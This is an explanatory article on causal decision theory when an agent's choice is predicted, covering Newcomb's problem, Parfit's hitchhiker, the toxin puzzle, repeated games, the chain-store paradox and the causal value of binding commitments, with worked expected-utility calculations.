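# Causal decision theory when others can simulate you, and the problem of binding commitments

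## Causal decision theory and being predicted

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT). Under EDT, an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen.

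Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory usually recommend the same choice. They can differ when another agent acts on a forecast of someone's choice, because the choice is then good evidence about the forecast but has no influence on it. A CDT agent in this situation often ends up poorer than if she had settled her choice earlier, and she can usually foresee this. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about what she can do in advance, and about whether her losses count against CDT when she can do nothing.

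### Acts, states and payoffs

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and a payoff for each act in each state. The agent does not know which state is actual, so she gives each one a probability. An act's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding state. Under both theories, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

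Choosing the states requires care. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and takes "I will pass" and "I will fail" as her states. If she passes, studying is worth 1 to her and not studying is worth 5. If she fails, studying is worth −8 and not studying is worth −2. Not studying is better in both states, so she decides not to study. Her reasoning is mistaken because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

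David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoided the mistake by building causation into the states. His states are "dependency hypotheses". Each one is a proposition, as specific as possible, about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The formal set-up in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* puts these hypotheses, written K, beside the acts, the outcomes, the agent's degrees of belief and her utilities. Lewis's formula for the causal expected utility of an act A is

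$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

where P(K) is the agent's probability for the hypothesis K, and u(A,K) is the value of what she gets by doing A if K is true.

Suppose the student thinks she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she does not. Three hypotheses then cover all the possibilities: she passes either way (probability 0.2), she passes only if she studies (0.7), or she fails either way (0.1). The expected utility of studying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. The expected utility of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

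The evidential formula differs in one place:

$$V(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\,u(A,K)$$

Here the agent weighs each hypothesis by its probability given that she does A. If her act gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true, P(K given A) equals P(K) and the two sums are the same, as they are for the student. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) describes the contrast in statistical terms. An EDT agent considers the average utility among people who actually perform the act, while a CDT agent considers the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act.

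### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates the two formulas, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is usually right, and she knows all of this.

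| | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that it dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every state. The contents of the opaque box do not depend on what she does now, so there are two dependency hypotheses: the million is there whatever she does, or it is absent whatever she does. Let p be her probability that it is there. The causal formula gives $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two, a difference of $1,000 for every value of p. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wishes the chooser well. The friend will advise taking both whether the box is empty or full. The chooser knows this without hearing the advice, so it seems odd for her to go against it.

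The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Call it R, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the evidential sums:

$$V(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000R$$
$$V(\text{two}) = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000(1-R)$$

When R is 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Taking one box has the higher value when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. Above that value, the two theories lead to opposite choices.

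That threshold is barely better than a coin toss, and it rises only to 0.55 if the larger prize is ten times the smaller. Nozick thought the conflict would trouble people only when the predictor was nearly infallible, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take one. Both are guesses about other people's intuitions. The arithmetic does not depend on either guess, and it implies that a Newcomb problem does not require a superhuman predictor.

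However, R has to be the chooser's own probability that the forecast matches her act, after she has taken into account everything she knows about herself. Ellery Eells used this point to argue that EDT favours two boxes after all. He argued that her beliefs and desires cause both the forecast and the choice. If she can introspect them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so one-boxing is no longer good news. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the inner sign that is supposed to carry the information. Critics reply that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires so well, or are unsure how these produce their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Simon Huttegger's point that the theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does, which is natural to suppose of a good predictor.

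Sjölander reports no consensus on which theory is right. People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. The textbook gives the usual reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. By the same reasoning, the one-boxers already had $1 million in front of them and passed up another $1,000.

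EDT has its own problem, which Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982. Suppose, in the textbook's version with pounds and an accuracy of 95 percent, that the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the chooser pays £100,000. Once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. The evidential formula values a future in which she takes both at £51,000, and one in which she stays ignorant and takes only the opaque box at £950,000 minus the fee. An EDT agent therefore pays £100,000 to avoid free information that bears directly on her choice.

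The business-class reply seems correct about the moment of choice, but it doesn't explain why the CDT agent's box was empty. It was empty because the predictor saw what she would do. It therefore helps to consider her situation ex ante, meaning from before the choice and, usually, from before the prediction. On the day before the predictor examines her, her disposition is one of the causes of what will go into the box. At 90 percent accuracy, the *causal* formula gives $900,000 for a disposition to take one box and $101,000 for a disposition to take both. These match the earlier evidential figures, but here she calculates them from the effects of her disposition.

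A defender of CDT can therefore hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take only one box but irrational to take only one. This position is unstable. Suppose the examination is on Monday and the choice is on Tuesday. Before the examination, the agent wants to be someone who will take only one box on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she wants to take both. Her values and her rule for choosing have not changed, and she could have foreseen the switch the week before.

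### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the twin

The same conflict can arise without boxes or a dedicated predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

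Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of acts in which no player could do better by changing only her own act. Some games have several equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is by far the worst result for both. The two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight are both equilibria.

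Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Let q be the probability that the other twin does whatever this one does. The evidential formula gives cooperating a value of 3q and defecting a value of q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, about 0.71. At 80 percent, the figure *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses for a similar partner, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. Under the causal formula, defecting is better however similar the twins are, because neither twin's act affects the other's. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and then Lewis, observed that each twin therefore faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's act replacing the opaque box.

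In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can try to prepare before the predictor examines her, but the twins may have no such opportunity. Their acts match because they think alike, and neither needs to have observed the other. A twin who privately binds herself to cooperating gains nothing unless doing so affects what the other twin does.

### Death in Damascus

A CDT agent knows what she wants to do in Newcomb's problem, but not in a case that Gibbard and Harper took from literature. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, has already made his prediction about the man and will wait for him in the predicted city.

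Let survival be worth 1 and dying 0, and let p be the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Fleeing to Aleppo has a causal expected utility of 1 − p, and staying in Damascus has p. If he starts out thinking Death is more likely to be in Damascus, he leans towards fleeing. But as he becomes more confident that he will flee, he has more evidence that Death predicted it, so p rises, and once p exceeds one half, staying looks better. As he then becomes more confident that he will stay, p falls below one half and fleeing looks better again.

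Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its classic statement, introduced the term "ratifiable" for a choice that still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. Neither city is ratifiable for the man. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not. A chooser who is confident that she will take only the opaque box should also be confident that it is full, and taking both would then get her $1,000 more.

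Tossing a coin can give the man a ratifiable option. If Death can foresee that he will toss a coin but not how it will land, and is equally likely to wait in either city, then neither city looks better than the toss. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. It works only if the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land and does not punish people for tossing it. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

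Choosing a ratifiable option does not guarantee doing well, either. In another of the textbook's cases, a demon has great predictive powers and the chooser may take one of three boxes. The transparent box always holds £100.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

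Choosing red undermines itself, since a chooser who is confident of taking red should expect £130 in the green box, £10 more than in the red. Choosing green undermines itself too, because both other boxes would then hold more. Of the three plain choices, only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100. Deliberation can also end in indecision, since a chooser who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the demon predicted red and a one-third chance that the demon predicted green expects £110 from either box. Someone the demon could rely on to take red would get £120, but she would have to pass up the extra £10 in the green box when the time came, and the causal formula gives her no reason to do that.

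### Policies, commitments and working backwards

To get the £120, the chooser needs a way to settle her choice before the demon predicts it. A commitment is a step that settles a later choice or changes its payoffs. It is binding if the agent cannot undo it when the time comes, or will not want to.

*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives the everyday example of nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits that a plaintiff brings in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a plaintiff threatens to sue, but a trial would cost her $14,000 and win her $10,000 on average. We can check whether her threat is worth anything by backward induction, which means starting with the last choice and working towards the present. If the defendant refuses to settle, the plaintiff would lose $4,000 on average by going to court, so she will drop the case. The defendant can see this, and therefore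 refuses.

Now suppose that before making any demand she pays her lawyer $6,000 of the fee, which is nonrefundable. At the last step, a trial would cost her only another $8,000 and bring in $10,000, so she would go ahead. A defendant who would rather not pay for a trial then has a reason to settle. The early payment helps her only by changing what the defendant expects her to do, and she comes out ahead if the settlement is more than $6,000.

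Backward induction relies on strong assumptions. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the players must know one another's payoffs, know that everyone is rational, and know that everyone else knows these things too. The defendant who refuses to settle is in effect predicting what the plaintiff will do, using only her payoffs and the assumption that she will act on them.

The example also shows the difference between an act, such as "go to court", and a policy, such as "go to court if he refuses, and sign if he settles". A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent might face. It is ex ante optimal if it is best from the ex ante standpoint, but it may still require an act that looks like a mistake once the agent has to carry it out. In Chicken, a driver whose policy is to go straight no matter what will beat any opponent who knows this and would rather lose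 than die, but if both drivers have this policy, both die.

### What an analyst has to find out

An analysis of a case where someone's choice is predicted must establish how and when the prediction is made. The predictor may use statistics about people like the chooser, examine the chooser herself, or simulate her reasoning about the same problem. If it runs a simulation, she may be unable to tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated copy, whose choice would cause the prediction. The method affects how strongly her choice is evidence of the prediction. The timing determines which of her actions can still influence the prediction, and therefore which effects on it causal decision theory counts as reasons to act.

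It also matters what the agent can do before the prediction is made, and whether she knows enough to do it. The plaintiff could pay her lawyer early, but the man in Damascus met Death after Death had made the prediction, so nothing the man resolved to do could affect it.

Even an agent with time to prepare needs something to make her follow her plan. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him once they reach town. The traveller has good reason to promise this, but once they arrive he has no further reason to pay. If the driver can tell that this is so, the promise won't persuade him unless something other than the traveller's later judgement will make the traveller keep it.

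## Working back through a sequence of choices

To judge a plan to accept the ride and pay later, the stranded traveller has to predict whether he will pay once he is in town. Economists were studying how people should plan around their own later choices more than a decade before Nozick wrote about Newcomb's problem.

### Naive and sophisticated choice

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over future dates. She discounts later satisfactions according to how far off they are, so the weights she gives them change as the dates approach. Strotz showed that she would generally not keep to her original plan if she were free to reconsider it, even if nothing unexpected had happened.

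Suppose she gives full weight to money she receives today and half weight to money she receives on any later day. She can have $60 on Tuesday or $100 on Wednesday. On Monday, the $60 is worth $30 to her and the $100 is worth $50, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday, the $60 is worth $60 to her and the $100 is still worth $50, so she takes the $60.

Economists now call her naive if she adopts Monday's plan and assumes that she will follow it. She is sophisticated if she first predicts what she will do on Tuesday and then plans around that. Collins explains in *Sophisticated present bias* that the naive agent reasons forward from today, while the sophisticated agent knows that she will still favour immediate rewards when the time comes. Two such people can be equally impatient but act differently on Monday because their forecasts differ. If a friend offers to put Tuesday's $60 out of reach for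 a $10 fee now, the naive agent sees no reason to pay. The sophisticated agent accepts, because $50 minus the $10 fee is more than the $30 she would otherwise end up with.

Strotz described two strategies for someone who has learned to distrust her own plans. She can precommit, by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for taking them. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. If she can't precommit, she can use what he called consistent planning and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. This is backward induction applied to one person, with her later selves treated as other players whose moves she can predict but not control.

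Strotz also worked out that the problem disappears if the agent discounts all future dates at a constant rate, because Tuesday and Wednesday then have the same relative weights on Monday as on Tuesday. Constant discounting does not help a CDT agent who faces Newcomb's predictor. She may not discount the future at all, and she changes her mind because she can no longer affect the prediction by the time she chooses. More patience would not remove her conflict, but she still needs Strotz's method of planning.

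### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is selfish and an expert at reading facial expressions. He asks whether the traveller will pay on arrival, and he doesn't want to bother taking him to small claims court. Suppose the rescue is worth $10,000 to the traveller and the fare is $100. With probability r, the driver correctly judges whether a traveller will pay, and r is the same for travellers who will pay and those who won't.

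The analysis starts with the last choice, which the traveller makes in town. Compared with staying in the desert, he is $9,900 better off if he pays and $10,000 better off if he refuses. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so under CDT he refuses. At the step before, a driver who can work this out has no reason to take him. If the driver is perfectly accurate, the traveller stays in the desert and gets nothing, although both of them would have preferred the ride with payment.

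Now compare two dispositions that he might have had before the driver looked at him:

$$U(\text{disposed to pay}) = 9{,}900r$$
$$U(\text{disposed to refuse}) = 10{,}000(1-r)$$

A traveller disposed to pay gets the ride when the driver judges him correctly, and a traveller disposed to refuse gets it when the driver makes a mistake. The disposition to pay does better when 19,900r is greater than 10,000, which means r must be above about 0.5025. If r is 0.9, the disposition to pay is worth $8,910 and the disposition to refuse $1,000. Raising the fare to Arbital's $1,000, with the value of the rescue unchanged, moves the threshold only to about 0.526, so the driver still needs very little skill for the disposition to pay to be worth having.

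Like the Newcomb chooser before her examination, the traveller has causal reasons to want the better disposition, but these do not give him a way to acquire it. Unlike her, he knows the prediction by the time he has to choose. EDT can lead to the same loss as CDT here. An EDT agent who is certain that she has reached town will also refuse to pay, because paying would no longer be evidence of anything good.

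A naive traveller sincerely plans to pay, because riding and paying is the best plan he can think of in the desert and he assumes he will carry it out. If the driver detects only present sincerity, the naive traveller gets the ride, changes his mind in town and keeps the whole $10,000. If the driver predicts what travellers actually do, he stays in the desert with the others. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the driver can detect only sincerity or can predict what the traveller will do. A sophisticated traveller cannot exploit the first kind of driver simply by deciding to be sincere, because he already knows that he won't pay once he is in town.

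### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a case in which the reward depends on the intention alone. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She will receive the money hours before the time for drinking, and she may keep it even if she changes her mind. The rules forbid her to arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist.

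Most people would gladly drink the toxin for $1 million, but the money is paid for intending at midnight to drink it the next afternoon. By that afternoon the agent either has the money or does not, and drinking would only add a day of illness. So she will not drink it, and she can work this out before midnight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), she presumably cannot form an intention to drink if she is confident that she will not. She can say "I will drink it" and wish that she would, but intending to do something partly means having settled that one will do it, and her reasoning has already settled that she will not.

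The causal formula does not cause this trouble by itself. Having the intention would bring her $1 million with no downside, so a CDT agent would form it if that were one of her available acts. It is not, because only an expectation that she will drink could support the intention, and her excellent reasons for having the intention are not reasons for drinking.

The traveller is in the same position. In the desert, he can decide to pay later only if he expects something in town to make him pay. Someone who feared that taking the billionaire's money without drinking from the vial would bring bad luck could expect to drink, and so could intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people have such convenient fears, but nobody can consciously plan on having one. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resolute choice, under which a plan worth adopting can itself make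 it rational for her to drink. Many of their readers find that conclusion hard to accept.

### Sequential causal decision theory

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) formalized this backward reasoning in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They had in mind artificial agents whose environment contains information about them, for example because another party has read their source code, but the definitions apply to any agent who acts repeatedly. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation that carries a payoff. The environment also has a hidden state, such as the contents of an opaque box, which may be correlated with the agent's actions.

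Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows and s the hidden state. The causal value of an act is

$$V(h,a) = \sum_e P(e \mid h, do(a))\,\big[u(e) + V(h,a,e)\big]$$

where u(e) is the immediate payoff and V(h,a,e) is the value of carrying on from there with the rest of the policy. After the last step, this further value is zero. The symbol do(a) means that the agent evaluates the act as an intervention from outside, which removes any influence of the hidden state on the act. Written out, the probability of an observation is

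$$P(e \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(e \mid s,h,a)$$

The first factor on the right contains h but not a. She therefore treats her past acts, which are part of the history, as evidence about the hidden state, but not the act she is now considering.

Everitt and colleagues then require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning that in every situation the agent might reach, it prescribes the act she considers best at that point. This is called sophisticated choice. If she drops her plan even though everything went as she expected, they say, she has failed to anticipate her own actions.

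Everitt and colleagues prove that, in their framework, a CDT agent cannot do better by choosing her whole policy at the start. For any history, the probabilities of the next observation are the same whether she intervenes on her next act alone or on all her remaining acts. Her later acts come after that observation, so they cannot influence it. Because she treats them as interventions, they also give her no evidence about the hidden state. The later acts therefore drop out when she sums the probabilities of everything that could follow.

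Evidential decision theory has no such result, so it splits into two sequential versions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent thinks she has a 50% chance of being infected. She can pay a doctor 4 units of utility to remove the parasite, and if she doesn't, she may meet a kitten. Untreated illness loses her 10 units. An EDT agent who considers only her next act values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so she pays for the cure. An EDT agent who considers her whole policy treats her plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that she is healthy. She values staying away at about −3.5, so she doesn't pay. A CDT agent sees the doctor, because her plans about kittens don't affect how likely she thinks she is to be ill.

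The same result explains why good resolutions do not help the traveller. In this framework, a plan has effects only through the acts that carry it out, and those come too late to influence the prediction. If adopting a plan has earlier effects, perhaps because the predictor can see the agent write it down, then writing it down is a separate act before the prediction, and the analyst should include it in the sequence.

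Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent in Newcomb's problem can, before the prediction, pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her owe a further $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She initially gives the opaque box an even chance of being full, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate. If she signs, the predictor expects her to take only the opaque box and fills it.

| Policy | Causal value | Evidential value |
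|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent works backwards from the final choice. If she has signed, she will take one box, because taking both would gain her $1,000 but require a $2,000 payment. If she has refused, she will take both. She therefore compares $700,000 for signing with $501,000 for refusing, and signs. An EDT agent expects to take one box anyway, so she refuses and keeps her $300,000. If the offer came after the prediction, the CDT agent would also refuse, because signing could no longer affect what is in the box.

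The $501,000 figure is questionable because it assumes an even chance that the box is full. A sophisticated agent can foresee that she will take both boxes if she refuses the contract, and she knows that the predictor is nearly always right. If she counts this forecast about herself as evidence, the chance that the box is full falls to about 1 percent, and refusing is worth only about $11,000 to her. She would then pay up to $989,000 for the contract, compared with $499,000 under the even chance. She would sign at $300,000 in either case, but at $600,000 she would sign only if she counted the forecast as evidence.

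### When the next predictor looks at today's choice

The contract works because the agent signs it before the prediction. In a longer series of games, an ordinary choice can have the same effect, since today's choice comes before tomorrow's prediction. Neal excludes this from Newcomb's problem by stipulating that participants have no motive to influence anyone's future predictions about them. He thinks this probably requires that nobody takes part twice. J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. In a real case, the analyst has to check whether anyone will use today's choice to predict the agent's next one.

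Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's boxes every day, and each day's predictor simply assumes that she will do what she did the day before. Let δ, her discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that she would receive in the next round. If she takes only the opaque box today, she gives up $1,000 now and finds $1 million in the opaque box tomorrow that would not otherwise have been there. She should take one box if

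$$1{,}000{,}000\,\delta > 1{,}000$$

which means that δ must be above 0.001. The condition is the same in every round except the last, because today's choice affects tomorrow's box and nothing after it. The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be no next round. An agent who is otherwise perfectly patient should take one box today if there is more than one chance in a thousand that she will play again.

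The predictor need not copy today's choice perfectly. If tomorrow's forecast matches today's choice with probability c and is the opposite otherwise, taking one box today raises the chance of a full box tomorrow by 2c − 1, and the threshold becomes 0.001/(2c − 1). At c = 0.6 the threshold is only 0.005. In ordinary life, the people who predict our behaviour are often people we will deal with again, which may explain some of the intuitive appeal of taking one box.

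Even a known last round does little harm here. Suppose there are ten rounds, the first box is empty and the CDT agent does not discount. On the last day she takes both boxes, because no later prediction depends on her choice. On each of the first nine days she takes only one, because that has better effects, so she does not need to resist temptation. She collects nothing on the first day, $1 million on each of the next eight and $1,001,000 on the last, for a total of $9,001,000. Someone who takes both boxes every day collects $10,000.

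### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, another player reacts to the agent's last move. The payoffs in each round are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Suppose the game has no fixed end and the other player follows a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

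If the agent always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If she defects now, she gets 5 today and then 1 in every later round, since she will have no reason to cooperate with someone who always defects. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. If the agent cares equally about money now and later, the game must have at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. This threshold is far above the 0.001 in the repeated Newcomb problem because the temptation is much larger relative to what she stands to lose.

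The threshold also depends on how the other player reacts. A player who follows tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent can defect once against him and then win back his cooperation by cooperating while he defects. She gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of the 3 and 3 she would get from steady cooperation. Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, that is, when δ is at least two thirds.

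Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, and there is no discounting. Against a mechanical copier, the agent will defect in the tenth round, because the copier cannot respond afterwards. Defecting in the ninth would gain her 2 at once, but he would then defect in the tenth, and she would get 1 there instead of 5. She therefore cooperates in the ninth, and similar calculations show that she should cooperate in all the earlier rounds. She gets 3 in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last, for a total of 32, compared with 14 if she had defected throughout.

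The result is very different if the other player also works backwards. Both players will defect in the tenth round whatever has happened before. Neither can then gain anything in the tenth round by cooperating in the ninth, so both will defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 10 in total, although they could have had 30 each. The result differs because the copier's next move depends on what the agent does now, whereas the strategic player has already worked out his later moves regardless of hers.

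This unravelling requires the players to be certain of each other's reasoning throughout the game. Suppose one of them cooperates in the first round, which the argument ruled out. The other might treat this as a mistake and keep defecting, or he might wonder whether his opponent copies his moves. If he takes the second possibility seriously, his best reply may be to cooperate for a while, which would give even a strategic player a reason to cooperate in the first round.

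### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten described the most famous case of such unravelling in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns, and in each town a local competitor is deciding whether to open one. The competitors decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. When a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

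| In each town | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| He enters and the manager shares | 2 | 2 |
| He enters and the manager fights | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town the manager has no later competitor to frighten, so she would share the market, and the last competitor therefore enters. The nineteenth competitor knows that a fight in his own town would not keep the twentieth out. The manager would gain nothing by fighting him, so he enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters, the manager always shares, and the chain earns 40.

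Selten accepted that this argument was logically correct but found it hard to believe as a guide to behaviour. A manager who fought the first few entrants would probably scare off most of the rest. If she fought in two towns, kept competitors out of the next fifteen and shared the last three, the chain would earn 81. Selten said he would try deterrence himself as the manager, and he expected most people who understood the argument to do the same.

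In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed how deterrence can be rational when competitors are slightly unsure what kind of manager they face. In their models, there is a small probability p that the manager is committed to fighting every entrant, whatever it costs her. Otherwise she is an ordinary manager with the payoffs in the table.

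We start again from the last town, where an ordinary manager will share and a committed one will fight. The last competitor expects 2(1 − p) if he enters and gets 1 if he stays out, so he stays out when p is above one half.

Now take the nineteenth town, and suppose that p is below one half. If an ordinary manager were certain to fight there, a fight would tell the last competitor nothing. He would enter anyway, and she would have fought for no benefit. If she were certain to share, a fight would prove that the manager was committed. The last competitor would then stay out, so an ordinary manager could give up 2 in the nineteenth town and gain 3 in the twentieth by fighting after all. Neither of these can be an equilibrium. In equilibrium she fights with an intermediate probability q, which leaves the last competitor, once he has seen a fight, thinking it exactly as likely as not that she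 is committed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The denominator is the total probability of a fight in the nineteenth town, so that probability must be 2p. The nineteenth competitor stays out if he thinks a fight is more likely than not, so p now only has to be above one quarter.

Each additional town halves the threshold again. With n towns left, a competitor stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ. If the competitors initially see a 1 percent chance that the manager is committed, the first fourteen stay out without any fighting, because 0.01 is greater than 1/128, the threshold with seven towns left. Competitors start entering when six towns are left. An ordinary manager can expect 70 from the first fourteen towns and 12 from the rest, or 82 in total. With all twenty towns left, a probability of one in a million would keep the first competitor out.

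The ordinary manager still chooses each act for its effects. She is willing to fight because a fight changes what later competitors believe about her, just as the repeated Newcomb chooser takes one box because of what the next predictor will infer. In another 1982 paper, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. If each player thinks there is a small probability that the other mechanically copies their moves, two strategic players can cooperate until near the end. The number of rounds in which they fail to cooperate has a limit that does not grow with the length of the game.

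A reputation of this kind depends on other people's ignorance. Competitors who simulated the manager's reasoning and found that she was ordinary would set p at zero. The threshold stays above zero however many towns there are, so every competitor would enter, and they would learn nothing from seeing her fight. She could not profit by imitating a committed manager. She would have to become one before the first competitor made his forecast, and he would have to be able to tell that she had.

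## Choosing what to commit to before the prediction is made

A CDT agent who can commit herself should judge the commitment by its expected effects, as she would any other act, because committing is something she does at a particular time.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes binding oneself as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes this from willpower. An agent with willpower always carries out her plans, but if she remains a CDT agent, she cannot carry out a plan that requires an act CDT rejects. To do better than an ordinary CDT agent, she needs an extra act, available now, that directly brings about the plan's outcome. Suppose for now that she has such an act and that it never fails.

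### The causal value of a commitment

Suppose the agent will take both of Newcomb's boxes unless she commits to taking one. Let F mean that the opaque box is full when she reaches it. The causal value of committing, compared with not committing, is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\big[P(F \mid do(\text{commit})) - P(F \mid do(\text{not}))\big] - 1{,}000$$

The bracket is the amount by which committing raises the chance of a full box. The last term is the $1,000 she gives up by leaving the transparent box. She should therefore commit if the increase in that chance is more than 0.001.

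Suppose she will face two Newcomb problems next week, each with its own boxes and predictor. Both predictors are 99 percent accurate. One examined her yesterday and has already set up his boxes, and the other will examine her tomorrow. Today she can commit to taking only the opaque box in either problem, in both or in neither. Let p be her probability that yesterday's predictor put money in his opaque box.

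| | If she commits | If she does not | Value of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | +$979,000 |
| Yesterday's predictor | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | −$1,000 |

Tomorrow's predictor will examine the agent after she has chosen whether to commit, so committing to take one box raises the chance of a full box from 1 percent to 99 percent. Yesterday's predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing she does today can change p, the chance that it filled the box. She therefore commits to taking one box from tomorrow's predictor and stays free to take both from yesterday's.

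Yesterday's predictor may have foreseen that the agent would have this chance to commit and predicted what she would do. If so, her committing to take only his opaque box would be excellent evidence that he had filled it. People who made both commitments would usually find $1 million in each opaque box. A CDT agent can accept all of this and still decline the commitment about yesterday's box, because she counts only how her commitment would change a prediction, and it can't change one already made.

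If the only commitment she can make covers both predictors, she should make it, because it is worth $978,000. She would pay up to $1,000 to exempt yesterday's predictor from it.

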